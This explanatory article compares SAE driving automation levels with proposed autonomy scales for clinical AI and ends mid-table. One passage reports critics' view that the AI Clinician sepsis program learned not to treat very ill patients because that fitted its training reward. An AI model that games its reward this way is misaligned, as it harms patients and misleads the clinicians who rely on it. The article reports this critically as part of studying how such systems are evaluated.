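# Levels of automation for healthcare AI, and why tolerable autonomy may differ between clinical settings

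## What the driving automation levels measure

A level of automation describes how a person and a machine divide a task. The best-known scale of these levels is for road vehicles. It runs from level 0, where a human does all the driving, to level 5, where the vehicle can drive itself on any road that a person could manage. Researchers and regulators have borrowed the scale for artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, where software now drafts clinical notes, reads scans and helps to set drug doses. Readers need to know what the scale measures in driving to judge how well it fits medicine.

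The scale comes from J3016, a document first issued in January 2014 by SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, aircraft and commercial-vehicle industries. SAE took most of it from a German government institute's 2013 scheme and added a sixth level at the top. In the latest revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, September 2026), SAE reworded the one-line description of each level, warning that these descriptions are not the definitions, but did not change the boundaries between levels. The fuller definitions and the examples used below come from the previous edition, which SAE International (2021) wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization.

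### The task, the fallback and the operating domain

SAE International's levels of driving automation cover the part of driving that happens in traffic, which SAE calls the "dynamic driving task": steering, accelerating and braking, noticing and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. The levels exclude deciding whether to travel, when, and by which route, which SAE calls strategic effort, so a car that chose its own destination would not move up a level by doing so.

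To count as driving automation, a system must also perform its share of the driving task continuously, from one event on the road to the next. SAE therefore excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts for a moment and leaves the driver with the same job as before, and blind-spot warnings, which only inform the driver. Even ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed whatever the car in front does, is level 0. Much clinical software only warns, so the exclusion of warnings matters for any comparison with medicine.

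The fallback is the person or mechanism that takes over when the system fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for, although SAE uses the word for the response itself. A person who takes over may keep driving by hand. An automated fallback brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, pulls over, parks and summons help. A system that can handle all normal traffic may still be unable to reach a safe stop when a sensor fails.

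A system's operating domain, which engineers call its "operational design domain", is the set of conditions for which they design and test it. For a car, these can include the type of road, weather, light, speed and clear lane markings, and all of them have to hold at once. SAE gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. For a clinical system, the operating domain consists of the tasks, patients, equipment and conditions for which its developers designed and tested it.

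### Three questions, six levels

The driving automation levels depend on who performs the driving task, who watches for trouble and takes over if needed, and under what conditions the system may run.

In SAE International's scheme, a system that controls either steering or speed is at level 1, and one that controls both at once is at level 2. If it also detects and responds to everything on the road that the driving task requires, it reaches level 3. If it can perform the fallback as well, it reaches level 4, and if it can do all this without being limited to an operating domain, it reaches level 5. In a set of slides, SAE framed the same tests as questions about whether the driver is steering or controlling speed, has to supervise the feature, and will act as the fallback.

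| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Operating domain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply | A car with emergency braking and ordinary cruise control |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead |
| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | A motorway feature that keeps both the lane and the gap |
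| 3: conditional automation | System | System | A person who responds to an alert | Limited | A feature that drives in motorway traffic jams |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited | A driverless taxi confined to one area |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | A car that could go wherever a competent driver could |

The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so a single car can operate at several levels on one trip. Its owner might drive manually to the motorway, turn on a level 3 feature in a traffic jam, and let a level 4 feature find a parking space at the end.

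### Watching and being on call

At both level 2 and level 3, the car steers and controls its speed, so the two can look the same to a passenger. At level 2, however, the system can recognise only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to watch the road and the system all the time and act without waiting for an alert. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to J3016, counts anyone who is expected to pay attention as "still driving".

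At level 3, the system monitors the road and its own performance. The person may stop watching but must respond when the system issues a "request to intervene" or when something on the car has obviously broken. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, states that "you must be available to take over upon request".

SAE International uses a fire alarm to explain how "receptivity" differs from monitoring. People respond to a fire alarm without having monitored it, and SAE expects the same of the person in a level 3 car. That person should feel the car pull to one side and take over if a front tyre bursts, but SAE does not expect them to notice if the glass drops out of a wing mirror. After a request to intervene, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds, during which the person has to return to a task they have not been following. Some cars will stop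 in their lane if nobody responds, but SAE treats that stop as the vehicle's last resort and does not count it as the fallback.

Most of the automation now on the road is below this break. In China more than 70% of new passenger cars have level 2 assistance, while the first level 3 models are on trial in designated areas, according to the newspaper 经济日报 (Economic Daily) in *智能辅助驾驶不是自动驾驶* ("Assisted driving is not automated driving", 2026). The newspaper also described two fatal crashes that ended in convictions. In one, a driver had set assisted cruise to 110 kilometres per hour and was looking down at a phone when the car killed a man who had stopped to rescue someone from an overturned van. The court sentenced the driver to one year and nine months in prison. In the other, a car with its navigation assistance switched on killed a man who was setting out a warning triangle behind his own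 car. The court convicted the driver even though it noted that this level 2 system could not recognise or avoid stationary obstacles. Both cases illustrate SAE's general rule that a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver, but two cases can't show how often drivers stop watching.

### From level 4 to level 5

While a level 4 system is engaged, nobody in the car takes any part in the driving. A person may sleep in the driver's seat on a motorway. When the motorway ends, the car may alert them to resume driving, and if they don't wake, it brings itself to a safe stop. A level 5 system would perform the same functions but would not be limited to a particular operating domain. It could drive anywhere in its region of the world, and in any conditions, that a typically skilled driver could manage. It would still qualify as level 5 if it stopped for a flooded road or a white-out,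 since a human driver would have to stop as well.

This one difference can cover a huge range of engineering difficulty. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's driverless taxis as the current example of level 4 and calls level 5 "so hard to achieve". But SAE International points out that airport shuttles have operated at level 4 for decades, because they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everything else out. A level 3 system that has to handle mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to engineer than a level 4 shuttle.

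SAE acknowledges that the division of roles and the range of conditions are independent, and that its levels combine them for simplicity. For levels 1 to 4, an accurate description of a feature therefore has to include both its level and its operating domain. "Level 4" alone could describe a shuttle between two terminals or a taxi in a city center.

### What a level leaves out

SAE International states in the 2026 revision of J3016 that it "is not a safety standard", so a level does not certify that a system is safe. Authorities set safety requirements separately. TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that China has published the final text of its first mandatory national safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems. The first global technical regulation on automated driving systems was formally approved in June 2026, and China Daily's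 *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) describes it as a step towards a common framework for safe deployment.

The manufacturer assigns a level based on what the feature is designed to do, rather than by measuring it, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could confirm the assignment. A prototype designed for level 4 counts as level 4 even while a test driver sits ready to intervene. A level 5 system would remain level 5 even if it met one road that it could not handle. Someone who falls asleep in a level 3 car remains its designated fallback, although they could not respond to an alert. A user can learn from the level which role the manufacturer expects them to play, but predicting how well they or the system will perform requires other evidence, such as crash records and tests.

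SAE describes the level numbers as nominal, meaning that they are labels rather than rankings of merit. It rejects fractions such as "level 2.5" and any suggestion that level 4 is "better" than level 2. A good level 2 system with an attentive driver could crash less often than a poor level 4 system. Whether a higher level is desirable depends on what people gain from handing over the task and what happens when the system goes wrong, and J3016 covers neither.

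### Automation and autonomy

Newspapers and some US state laws call these vehicles autonomous, but SAE International avoids the word. SAE explains that robotics researchers first used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, and that it later became a synonym for "automated". This looser usage hides how much a vehicle may depend on outside help, such as data from elsewhere. In law, "autonomy" means the capacity to govern oneself, which no car has, since even the most advanced system follows its algorithms and its users' commands. SAE prefers "automation", the use of machines to replace human labour, because it describes the work without implying independence.

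The word "autonomous" is still useful for clinical AI if it has one narrow meaning. A clinical system is autonomous when its output affects a patient's care without a clinician reviewing it first, and assistive when a clinician sees the output and makes the decision. Software that outlines a suspicious shadow on a chest X-ray for a radiologist to consider is assistive. If a hospital let the same software, with no change to its code, issue reports on normal X-rays that no radiologist had read, it would be autonomous for those X-rays.

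A system's degree of automation can therefore differ from its degree of autonomy. A program that fully automates a laborious measurement on a heart scan is still assistive if a cardiologist decides what to do about the result. A simple rule that changes the rate of a drug pump automates far less work, but it is autonomous if the new rate takes effect before anyone checks it.

An autonomous system may still have a clinician supervising it or on call. A supervising clinician watches or reviews the system's work and can overrule it, though sometimes only after the output has taken effect. An on-call clinician does not watch, but the system or the patient can summon them. The difference between these roles resembles the difference between levels 2 and 3. The medical scales divide the range between assistive and fully autonomous systems more finely.

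Four kinds of clinical AI differ widely in how they divide work between clinician and machine. Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. Image readers look for disease in X-rays, scans, photographs of the retina and similar images, and may advise a specialist or deliver a result themselves. Prescribing and dosing systems range from software that suggests a drug to pumps that adjust insulin every few minutes according to a glucose sensor. Surgical robots hold and move instruments inside the body, and most of those in hospitals move only as a surgeon directs them from a console. SAE does not count the remote driving of a car as automation, and by the same reasoning even a sophisticated robot of this kind automates very little of an operation.

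## How clinical AI has been sorted into levels

Medicine has no agreed equivalent of J3016. Since 2017, researchers and professional bodies have proposed at least ten scales for clinical AI, many of them for a single specialty or type of software. The same product can rank near the bottom of one scale and at the top of another.

### Ladders modelled on driving

Regulators and developers have often called medical software either assistive or fully autonomous. In *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, Bitterman, Aerts and Mak (2020) wanted a finer scale that tracked risk and could guide regulation and testing. They named five levels: data presentation, decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. A system's level depends on who watches the patient and responds, whether a backup decision-maker is available, and how narrow the medical field and population are. These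 criteria are close to SAE International's criteria for driving automation, which cover the driving task, the fallback and the operating domain. Under conditional automation, a clinician is still the backup. A fully automated system would work in any medical setting, which Bitterman and colleagues thought unlikely to be safe in the near term because developers would have to repeat the clinical evaluation for each new field and population.

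Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, also use five levels, but number them from 0 to 4. Level 0 is care without any AI, included as a baseline so that engineers can compare the performance and safety of every other level with ordinary care. A level 4 system has no human backup, but only has to handle situations within its defined scope of use. It therefore resembles SAE's level 4, and the scale has no level for a system that works everywhere.

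### One drug dose at each level

Festor and colleagues, who work on the treatment of sepsis (a severe infection with organ failure), illustrate their levels with a system for giving drugs. Suppose a patient with sepsis is receiving a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, through a pump. At level 0, a clinician reads the monitor, chooses the dose and sets the pump.

At level 1, the system calculates a dose and displays it. Clinicians may consult or ignore it, but one of them still sets the pump, and they are responsible for the dose. Festor and colleagues compare this with satellite navigation, which a driver can disregard in favour of road signs. They demand relatively little of a level 1 system because the team should be able to work without it and a fault should barely affect the treatment.

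At level 2, the system changes the dose while a doctor continually checks its work and can take over at any moment. The system does not need to call the doctor, who is still responsible for the result. Festor and colleagues place prototype anaesthesia systems at this level. These systems adjust the flow of a sedative according to the patient's brain activity while an anaesthetist supervises.

Their level 2, however, includes both assistive and autonomous systems, because it allows either a person or the machine to deliver the dose. The system is assistive if a nurse has to approve and enter each new dose, but autonomous if the pump changes the dose by itself while a clinician supervises.

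At level 3 the doctor stops watching the system and is on call instead. The system changes the dose and alerts the doctor when it is too uncertain, so it must now detect when its own output may be wrong. The patient must also be able to safely tolerate the delay before the doctor responds. Festor and colleagues give the example of ventilators that adapt to the patient to speed up weaning, the gradual withdrawal of breathing support. From this level upwards, they assign the final decision and the burden of responsibility to the AI. That leaves open which person or company would answer for a harmful dose.

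At level 4, nobody is available to respond if the system calls for help. In 2021, Festor and colleagues considered this unrealistic for drug dosing and doubted that it would ever be desirable in medicine.

The levels do not record who chose the treatment goal. An anaesthesia pump that holds a target set by the anaesthetist carries out a precise instruction, even though it changes the dose itself. Festor and colleagues also developed the AI Clinician, a program that learns a strategy for giving fluids and vasopressors from records of past treatment. It has no such target, because doctors disagree about what sepsis treatment should aim for. For example, large volumes of fluid may improve the circulation for a while but raise the risk of kidney failure later. Festor and colleagues consider a system autonomous once it no longer works to a precise human specification. By that test, the pump and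 the AI Clinician could be assigned the same level and still differ in how much a person has decided beforehand.

### How the rungs change with the specialty

In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots. A level 0 surgical robot follows the surgeon's movements, though it may scale them down. At level 1, it guides or restrains the instrument while the surgeon keeps continuous control. At level 2, the surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it while the surgeon monitors. At level 3, the robot works out possible strategies, the surgeon selects or approves one, and the robot carries it out without close oversight. Yang and colleagues judged that some devices had already reached level 3.

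Their level 4 robot makes medical decisions under the supervision of a qualified doctor, much as a trainee surgeon operates under a senior one. Only a level 5 robot needs no human. "High autonomy" in a robot therefore leaves more for a person to do than "high automation" in a car, which needs no driver.

*Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) uses SAE's six levels and most of their names. At level 2, software may sort scans by urgency, but no diagnosis is final until a radiologist approves it. A level 3 system makes diagnoses without supervision under the conditions it was trained for, and a radiologist must be available to override it when those conditions do not hold. The paper illustrates the danger of working outside those conditions with a COVID-19 detector that researchers built on data from Hong Kong hospitals, which did very well on Chinese data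 sets and worse on German ones.

A level 4 radiology system already has to work across conditions, unlike a level 4 car, and needs a radiologist only in complex cases. At level 5, the system handles the case from the initial diagnosis to the written report. Ghuwalewala and colleagues still expect human radiologists to make the final decision at this level, which is hard to reconcile with calling it full automation.

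The most recent of these ladders keeps the operating domain at every level where a system can act. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) calls it the "clinical operating domain" and includes the setting, type of imaging, patients, procedure, reasons not to treat, and period in which a step can still be reversed. A car's operating domain has no equivalent of that last item. Software that plans the stages of an orthodontic aligner leaves time to correct a mistake, but a robot that drills bone does not. Children may need a narrower domain than adults because their jaws are still growing and they move more during imaging.

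Shujaat's levels 1 and 2 support and advise the dentist. At level 3 a system may act, for example by guiding a drill along a path the dentist has approved, while the dentist watches and can stop it. Level 4 systems run multi-step workflows and refer exceptions to a clinician. Level 5 systems operate without real-time supervision, but only within a tightly restricted domain, such as a remote screening unit. SAE removes this kind of limit at its level 5. Shujaat presents the scheme as a concept not yet validated.

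### Sorting by what the software delivers

Other scales classify systems by their output. A 2021 study by Lyell and colleagues, summarised in Macquarie University's *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making*, examined how 49 machine-learning devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divided tasks with clinicians. An assistive device duplicates part of the clinician's work. In breast screening, for example, the device and the clinician both look for possible cancers, and the clinician decides. An "autonomous information" device supplies information that the clinician uses, such as a measurement of lung volume. An "autonomous decision" device makes the decision itself.

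Slides from IMDRF (2022), a forum of medical device regulators, list 12 devices that provide information, 23 that assist decisions and 14 that decide in place of an expert. The slides put information first and assistance second, while the original study ranks assistive devices lowest. The slides' order makes sense because a lung measurement leaves more for the clinician to decide than a suggested diagnosis does. The study's order is also reasonable, since a clinician is more likely to check a suggested diagnosis than to repeat a measurement.

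The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the code set that US doctors use to report and bill for their services. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, distinguishes three kinds of software. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data that a clinician has to interpret. Augmentative software derives a new and clinically meaningful quantity or category, such as a risk score. Autonomous software reaches its own interpretation without a clinician being involved at the time.

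The AMA further divides autonomous software into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a clinician must accept or reject. At Level II, a clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop the software before it acts. At Level III, the software starts treatment and continues unless a clinician intervenes. A Level I treatment recommendation can therefore be "autonomous" for billing but assistive in the narrow sense.

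When AMA introduced the scheme in 2021, only one CPT code covered a service classified as AI. The panel has since accepted 43, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. AMA revised the definitions because applicants and reviewers had trouble telling the categories apart, particularly assistive from augmentative. The problem may persist, because the new text gives "risk for" as typical wording for an assistive output and "risk scores" as an example of augmentative ones. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026), a blog post consisting mostly of commentary by two AI models, points to this overlap and to the lack of a step-by-step decision rule.

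### Language models and agents

Language models can do many different jobs in the same conversation, so the newer scales classify what a model is allowed to do. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels. For example, if a patient might need an MRI scan, a model at L0 explains what MRI is. At L1 it extracts or summarises information from the patient's records. At L2 it advises whether this patient should have the scan. At L3 it gathers earlier results, drafts the order and places it in a queue for a clinician's approval. L3 is the highest level, and a person still reviews each action.

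Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, sort medical agents into three levels. These agents are programs that plan a task, use other software and revise their work as results come in. An assisted agent makes suggestions, and a clinician confirms every one. A cooperative agent breaks down the task and runs tools by itself, but a clinician reviews the result before it affects care. A fully autonomous agent would check the quality of an image, make the diagnosis, write the report and schedule the follow-up, calling a human only for exceptions. Zhu and colleagues found no current system that fully reaches this level.

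*BehaviorSFT* (Kim, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts SAE's six levels to healthcare agents to study initiative. Agents at levels 1 and 2 mostly respond to requests, and from level 3 they should also raise problems that nobody has asked about. In one example, a clinician asks an agent to confirm a medication list that includes a drug to which the patient is allergic. An agent that volunteers a warning shows more initiative than one that only answers the question, but it is still assistive because the clinician decides what to do about the drug.

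| Scale | Covers | Levels | Highest level | Responsibility in the definition? | What receives a level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Medical robots | 6 (0–5) | Robot performs entire operations | No | A robot's role in a procedure |
| Bitterman and colleagues | Medical AI in general | 5 (1–5) | System works alone in any medical setting | Only for monitoring and response | A system in its intended use |
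| Festor and colleagues | Clinical decision systems | 5 (0–4) | System decides within its scope, with no human backup | Yes | A system in a given task and setting |
| Lyell's group at Macquarie University | Machine-learning devices | 3 | Device makes the decision for its task | No | The device's own task |
| Ghuwalewala and colleagues | Radiology | 6 (0–5) | System handles a case from diagnosis to report | No | The radiology workflow |
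| Ye and colleagues | Medical language models | 4 (0–3) | Model prepares actions for human review | No | The actions the model may take |
| AMA | Services with billing codes | 3 categories, the last with 3 levels | Software starts treatment, which continues unless a clinician intervenes | No | The software's output |
| Zhu and colleagues | Medical agents | 3 | Agent runs the workflow and calls a human for exceptions | No | The whole workflow |
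| Shujaat | Dental AI | 6 (0–5) | System works alone in a very restricted domain | Yes | Each function separately |

### A hard case: IDx-DR

IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. A general practitioner can refer a patient to a specialist based on a positive result, without interpreting the photographs. The software is therefore autonomous in the narrow sense.

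Wellnhofer (2022), in *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, places IDx-DR at "the most advanced autonomy level (full automation)". IDx-DR is fully automated in the sense that no doctor takes part in the reading, but it is not level 5 in SAE's sense because its use is too limited. The FDA authorised it for a narrow group, which the American Academy of Ophthalmology describes as people aged 22 or older with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and it looks for only one disease above one threshold of severity. Wellnhofer cites the scale of Bitterman and colleagues for the label, but full automation on that scale also requires a system that could work in any medical setting.

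Level 4, high automation, fits IDx-DR better, provided that the system can also perform its own fallback. Fallback is easier for software that reads photographs than for a car. The software can decline to give a result if the images are too poor, as they were for about 4% of patients in its trial. The patient still needs an eye examination, but a short wait is usually safe. Similarly, a driverless car that pulls over and summons help still counts as level 4. On that reading, IDx-DR provides high automation of screening for diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who haven't already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

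The other scales classify IDx-DR differently. Lyell's group puts it in the top category, among devices whose output replaces an expert's decision. AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) used retinal imaging as its example of autonomous AI, but according to Discoveries in Health Policy, the revised version places that service at Level I, the lowest of the three autonomous levels. That would fit AMA's definition, because someone still has to act on the recommended referral. However, a general practitioner who cannot read retinal photographs can accept or refuse the result but has little way to check it. A dental system with a similar role could reach Shujaat's level 5, because that level allows a restricted domain. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Delivery* treats IDx-DR as automation of a narrow task and contrasts it with fully autonomous medical care.

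Most of this disagreement is about the word "full", which can refer to the absence of a doctor from one step, to the range of patients and settings, or to the whole course of care. Wellnhofer also reports that critics dispute that IDx-DR is a good example of autonomous AI for medical imaging, because it recommends a referral and not a treatment, while an output in radiology may put patients at much greater risk. Their objection is about the consequences of an error, and it could justify different rules for two level 4 systems.

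### Where the scales part ways

All of these scales rank systems by how much a clinician still does, and at the lower levels the clinician makes the decision. Most also mark a point at which the system begins to act. But the same number describes different arrangements on different scales, so a clinical system's level is hard to interpret unless the scale is named. At level 3, Ye and colleagues' language model waits for approval of each action, Shujaat's robot drills while a dentist watches, and Festor and colleagues' dosing system runs without supervision until it requests help. The dentist's role is close to that of a driver at level 2 of the driving automation scale.

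The scales have between three and six levels. A scale with fewer levels hides distinctions but may be easier to apply consistently. When two members of Lyell's group independently rated the 49 devices on their three-level scale, they agreed almost completely. Shujaat's six levels have not been tested this way. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a legal analysis of European Union data protection law, also uses three levels: assistance, partial automation and full automation. Its middle level contains systems that make the medical decision but request human input in certain cases, so even this short scale includes systems with a clinician on call.

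Festor and colleagues include responsibility in their levels, transferring it from the human to the AI at level 3. Shujaat also includes it, but has clinicians share it from level 3 and moves it to institutions and regulators at the top level. By contrast, Macquarie University's *How machine learning supports clinician decision making* keeps clinicians accountable for diagnoses and treatments whatever the AI contributes. When levels include responsibility, hospitals can see that a change of level should also change who answers for errors. But a court ruling or a new contract could then move a system to another level even though neither the software nor the clinician's work had changed. It is clearer to describe who does what before arguing about who should answer for it.

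The scales also differ in how much of the work they rate, so they can reasonably classify the same device differently. Some FDA-approved programs check brain scans for signs of stroke and alert a doctor. Festor and colleagues rate the patient's care as a whole and put these programs at level 1, because the programs only support the clinicians who will diagnose and treat the patient. Lyell's group rates the single step of triage and puts such devices in its highest category, because the device itself selects which scans to flag for attention.

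Shujaat rates each function separately. For a dental implant, software that outlines the anatomy on a scan for the dentist to confirm is at level 2, and the robot that then guides the drill is at level 3. Both need accuracy tests, but the robot also needs tests of whether the dentist can interrupt it in time. A single level for the whole product would not show which tests each part needs.

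## Where the comparison with driving holds and where it fails

The argument for borrowing the driving automation levels rests on four premises:

1. A clinical task has clear edges, as driving does.
2. Every way of dividing control between a person and a machine has a place on one line, from less automation to more.
3. More automation brings more risk, so a higher level calls for stronger evidence.
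4. When the system fails, someone or something can take over.

Each premise is true of some clinical systems and false of others.

### The edges of the task

The comparison works best for a device with one narrow job. *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) adapts SAE's six levels to the pumps that deliver drugs into patients' veins in intensive care. It puts the "smart" pumps of the time, which check the identity of the drug and the patient, at level 2. Its level 5 example is an imaginary pump that gives insulin to a 68-year-old with diabetes and sepsis. The pump measures blood sugar continuously through a central vein and learns how much insulin the patient needs, within programmed limits. This resembles keeping a car in its lane, because the work is continuous and the next few readings will reveal a poor dose.

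The level numbers, however, don't mean the same thing in healthcare as in driving. The hypothetical pump calls a nurse when it can't control the patient's blood sugar. Under SAE's definitions, a system that relies on a person to take over would be level 3, and one restricted to a single drug and type of ward would be level 4 at most.

Even the limits of this task are unclear. Sujan and colleagues found that intensive care nurses sometimes give a drug first and get the doctor to write the prescription afterwards, depending on the drug's risk, the urgency and whether the doctor is free. This breaks the protocol but keeps the unit running. A pump that wouldn't start without an electronic prescription would prevent this, unless its designers added an override. The device would then be enforcing prescription rules as well as adjusting the infusion rate.

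Most care is much less like driving. A patient with a persistent cough may go through an interview, a scan, a diagnosis, a prescription and several follow-up visits, each with different staff. If someone misses a small tumour on the scan, the mistake may not show for months, and by then its effect is hard to separate from that of a late appointment. *AI in medicine vs. aviation* (Lazarus, 2026), a physician's opinion piece, draws a similar contrast with aircraft. Investigators can usually trace a failure of cockpit automation to a known category, such as a sensor error or a lapse in training, while failures in medicine also involve trust, money, timing and access to care. Because feedback in medicine is slow, a hospital that gives a diagnostic system too much autonomy may treat many more patients before it finds out.

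### Disputed goals

A passenger chooses a car's destination, and the SAE levels don't cover that choice. Lazarus writes that in the hardest clinical cases "the destination itself may be contested". One patient with advanced cancer may want every extra month, while another with the same scan results wants to avoid more chemotherapy. Software that recommends a treatment has to favour some outcome, so its developers may partly decide what treatment should aim for before any patient arrives.

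The AI Clinician's developers found that, on average, fewer patients died when doctors' decisions had matched the sepsis program's. But critics cited by Sujan and colleagues objected that the program had seemingly learned not to treat very ill patients. That strategy fitted the reward used in training but would be unacceptable on a ward. The program's level of automation, whether high or low, would not have revealed this problem.

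Many clinical goals, such as keeping blood sugar within a range, are uncontroversial, but the right range can still vary. In another of Sujan and colleagues' scenarios, a patient with sepsis needs tighter control than usual and the pump fails to detect this.

### One line of control

SAE puts warnings at level 0 because the driver still does all the driving. In healthcare, advice can change a patient's treatment even though the software never acts. Sujan and colleagues cite research on mammograms in which incorrect computer output made radiologists perform worse on certain difficult cases. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, warn that clinicians may anchor on a suggested diagnosis and discount information that only they have, such as how the patient looks from the end of the bed. A scale that rises only when the machine takes over work will put such advice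 near the bottom, however much it influences clinicians' decisions.

Independence is also hard to rank. Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues argue in *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* that autonomy is a relation, so a description has to say what the machine is independent from. The insulin pump runs without a nurse from minute to minute, but within limits that someone else programmed. A program that reads retinal photographs needs no eye specialist, but depends on whoever takes the pictures. Neither obviously belongs at a higher level of autonomy than the other.

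### Automation and risk

If a hospital keeps the same software and removes the clinician's review, it loses a chance to catch errors. For a given task, it is therefore reasonable to demand more evidence at a higher level of automation. Across different tasks, however, a higher level does not reliably mean higher risk, so the level is a poor substitute for an estimate of risk. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of clinical robots, rates structured patient intake and triage as "high autonomy" and most surgical robots as low. Yet the main dangers of an intake robot are miscommunication, poor escalation and loss of privacy, while a surgical error can do irreversible physical harm. This pattern does not show that automation is harmless, since designers keep surgeons in control partly because the stakes are high.

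Driving and healthcare also differ in what happens without automation. A driver who switches off a car's motorway feature can normally drive the car instead. If a rural clinic turns down a screening system, there may be no specialist to read the images, and some patients will go unscreened. The fair comparison for that clinic is between the system's errors and the disease that would otherwise go undetected, whereas a city hospital with specialists on site can compare the system's errors with the specialists' own.

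This difference is one of degree. Dong and colleagues note that self-driving cars are also meant for people who cannot drive because of a disability or a legal restriction. A shortage of specialists also does not always call for high autonomy. Wu and colleagues describe two studies of abdominal ultrasound for rural patients in which a distant specialist controlled a robot over a 5G connection. Image quality and diagnoses were comparable with those of an ordinary examination, though the scan took longer. Wu and colleagues rate this arrangement as low autonomy.

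### Taking over

In a level 3 car, the person who must take over is already in the driver's seat, whereas a hospital has to find someone. Sujan and colleagues divide the handover into four decisions: when to hand over, to whom, with what information and by what means. The insulin pump could raise an alert when it predicts trouble or wait until it has failed. An alarm reaches a nurse at the bedside, while a text message could reach a doctor elsewhere. Whoever responds will want to know how much insulin the pump has given so far and where the patient's blood sugar is heading.

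Research on driving is useful here because the human problem, relying too much on automation, is much the same in healthcare. Sujan and colleagues cite a study in which drivers received training on the limits of an autonomous car. Within a week they were relying on it and spending most of their time on their phones or reading.

The idea of a safe stop applies better to software that reads photographs than to treatment. If a pump stops giving a vasopressor, the patient's blood pressure may fall, and a robot can't abandon a half-sewn join in the bowel. Wu and colleagues point out that a pause that is acceptable in low-risk work may require an immediate handover in surgery. Some errors, such as a plausible but wrong diagnosis, never trigger a fallback because no alarm alerts anyone to take over.

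### The older criticism of levels

Engineers debated levels of automation long before anyone applied them to clinical AI. Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people control machines remotely, introduced the idea in 1978. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) starts from the observation that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. It divides the single scale into four, for gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage can be automated to any degree.

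The model also gives designers a procedure, which *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* summarises. For each stage, they choose a degree of automation and consider how it would affect the workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills of the people who remain. If the effects are too harmful, they adjust the degree and try again. They consider the system's reliability and the seriousness of a bad outcome only once the effects on people are acceptable.

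The stages fit some clinical work well. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* applies them to how staff check a patient's medicines on admission to hospital. Compiling the list of medicines is information gathering, finding discrepancies is analysis, choosing what to do about each one is decision, and updating the record and telling the care team are action.

The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) went further and advised the Pentagon to stop using levels to guide design. The board, a committee of outside advisers, reviewed many studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process". A military mission involves many functions, some of them simultaneous. No single level describes the whole aircraft, because the division of work between person and computer can differ for each function and change between take-off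 and landing. The board also thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from its cooperation with the operator, which left gaps that extra staff had to fill. A surgical operation also has phases. A system might hold an anaesthetic steady for an hour but leave the anaesthetist to put the patient to sleep and wake them.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues supported the board in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013) and added that "autonomy" has two meanings. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA gave its early Mars rovers less freedom than their abilities allowed because a failure would have been so expensive. The opposite mistake is to give a machine more freedom than it can handle. Because a machine can be low on one measure and high on the other, they conclude that levels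 do not always form an order. If a mediocre program sends diagnoses straight to patients while a radiologist rereads every result from an excellent one, a scale based on human involvement ranks the mediocre program higher.

The levels have critics within driving too. *Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by researchers in aviation and military automation, argues that level 2 leaves the driver whatever the engineers could not automate. That is mostly watching for rare failures, which people do badly over long periods. A hospital that used level 2 as a model for designing its own systems would have the same problem.

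### A sepsis alert in four stages

An alert might collect vital signs and test results from the electronic record, interpret them as probable sepsis, and prompt a clinician to see the patient. It would do a great deal of analysis but take no action on treatment. The table compares it with two other hypothetical systems, one that recommends a drug dose and one that also delivers it.

| Stage | Sepsis alert | Dosing adviser | Self-adjusting pump |
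|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High | High | High |
| Analysing it | High | High | High |
| Deciding | Low: asks for a review | High: recommends a dose | High: selects a dose |
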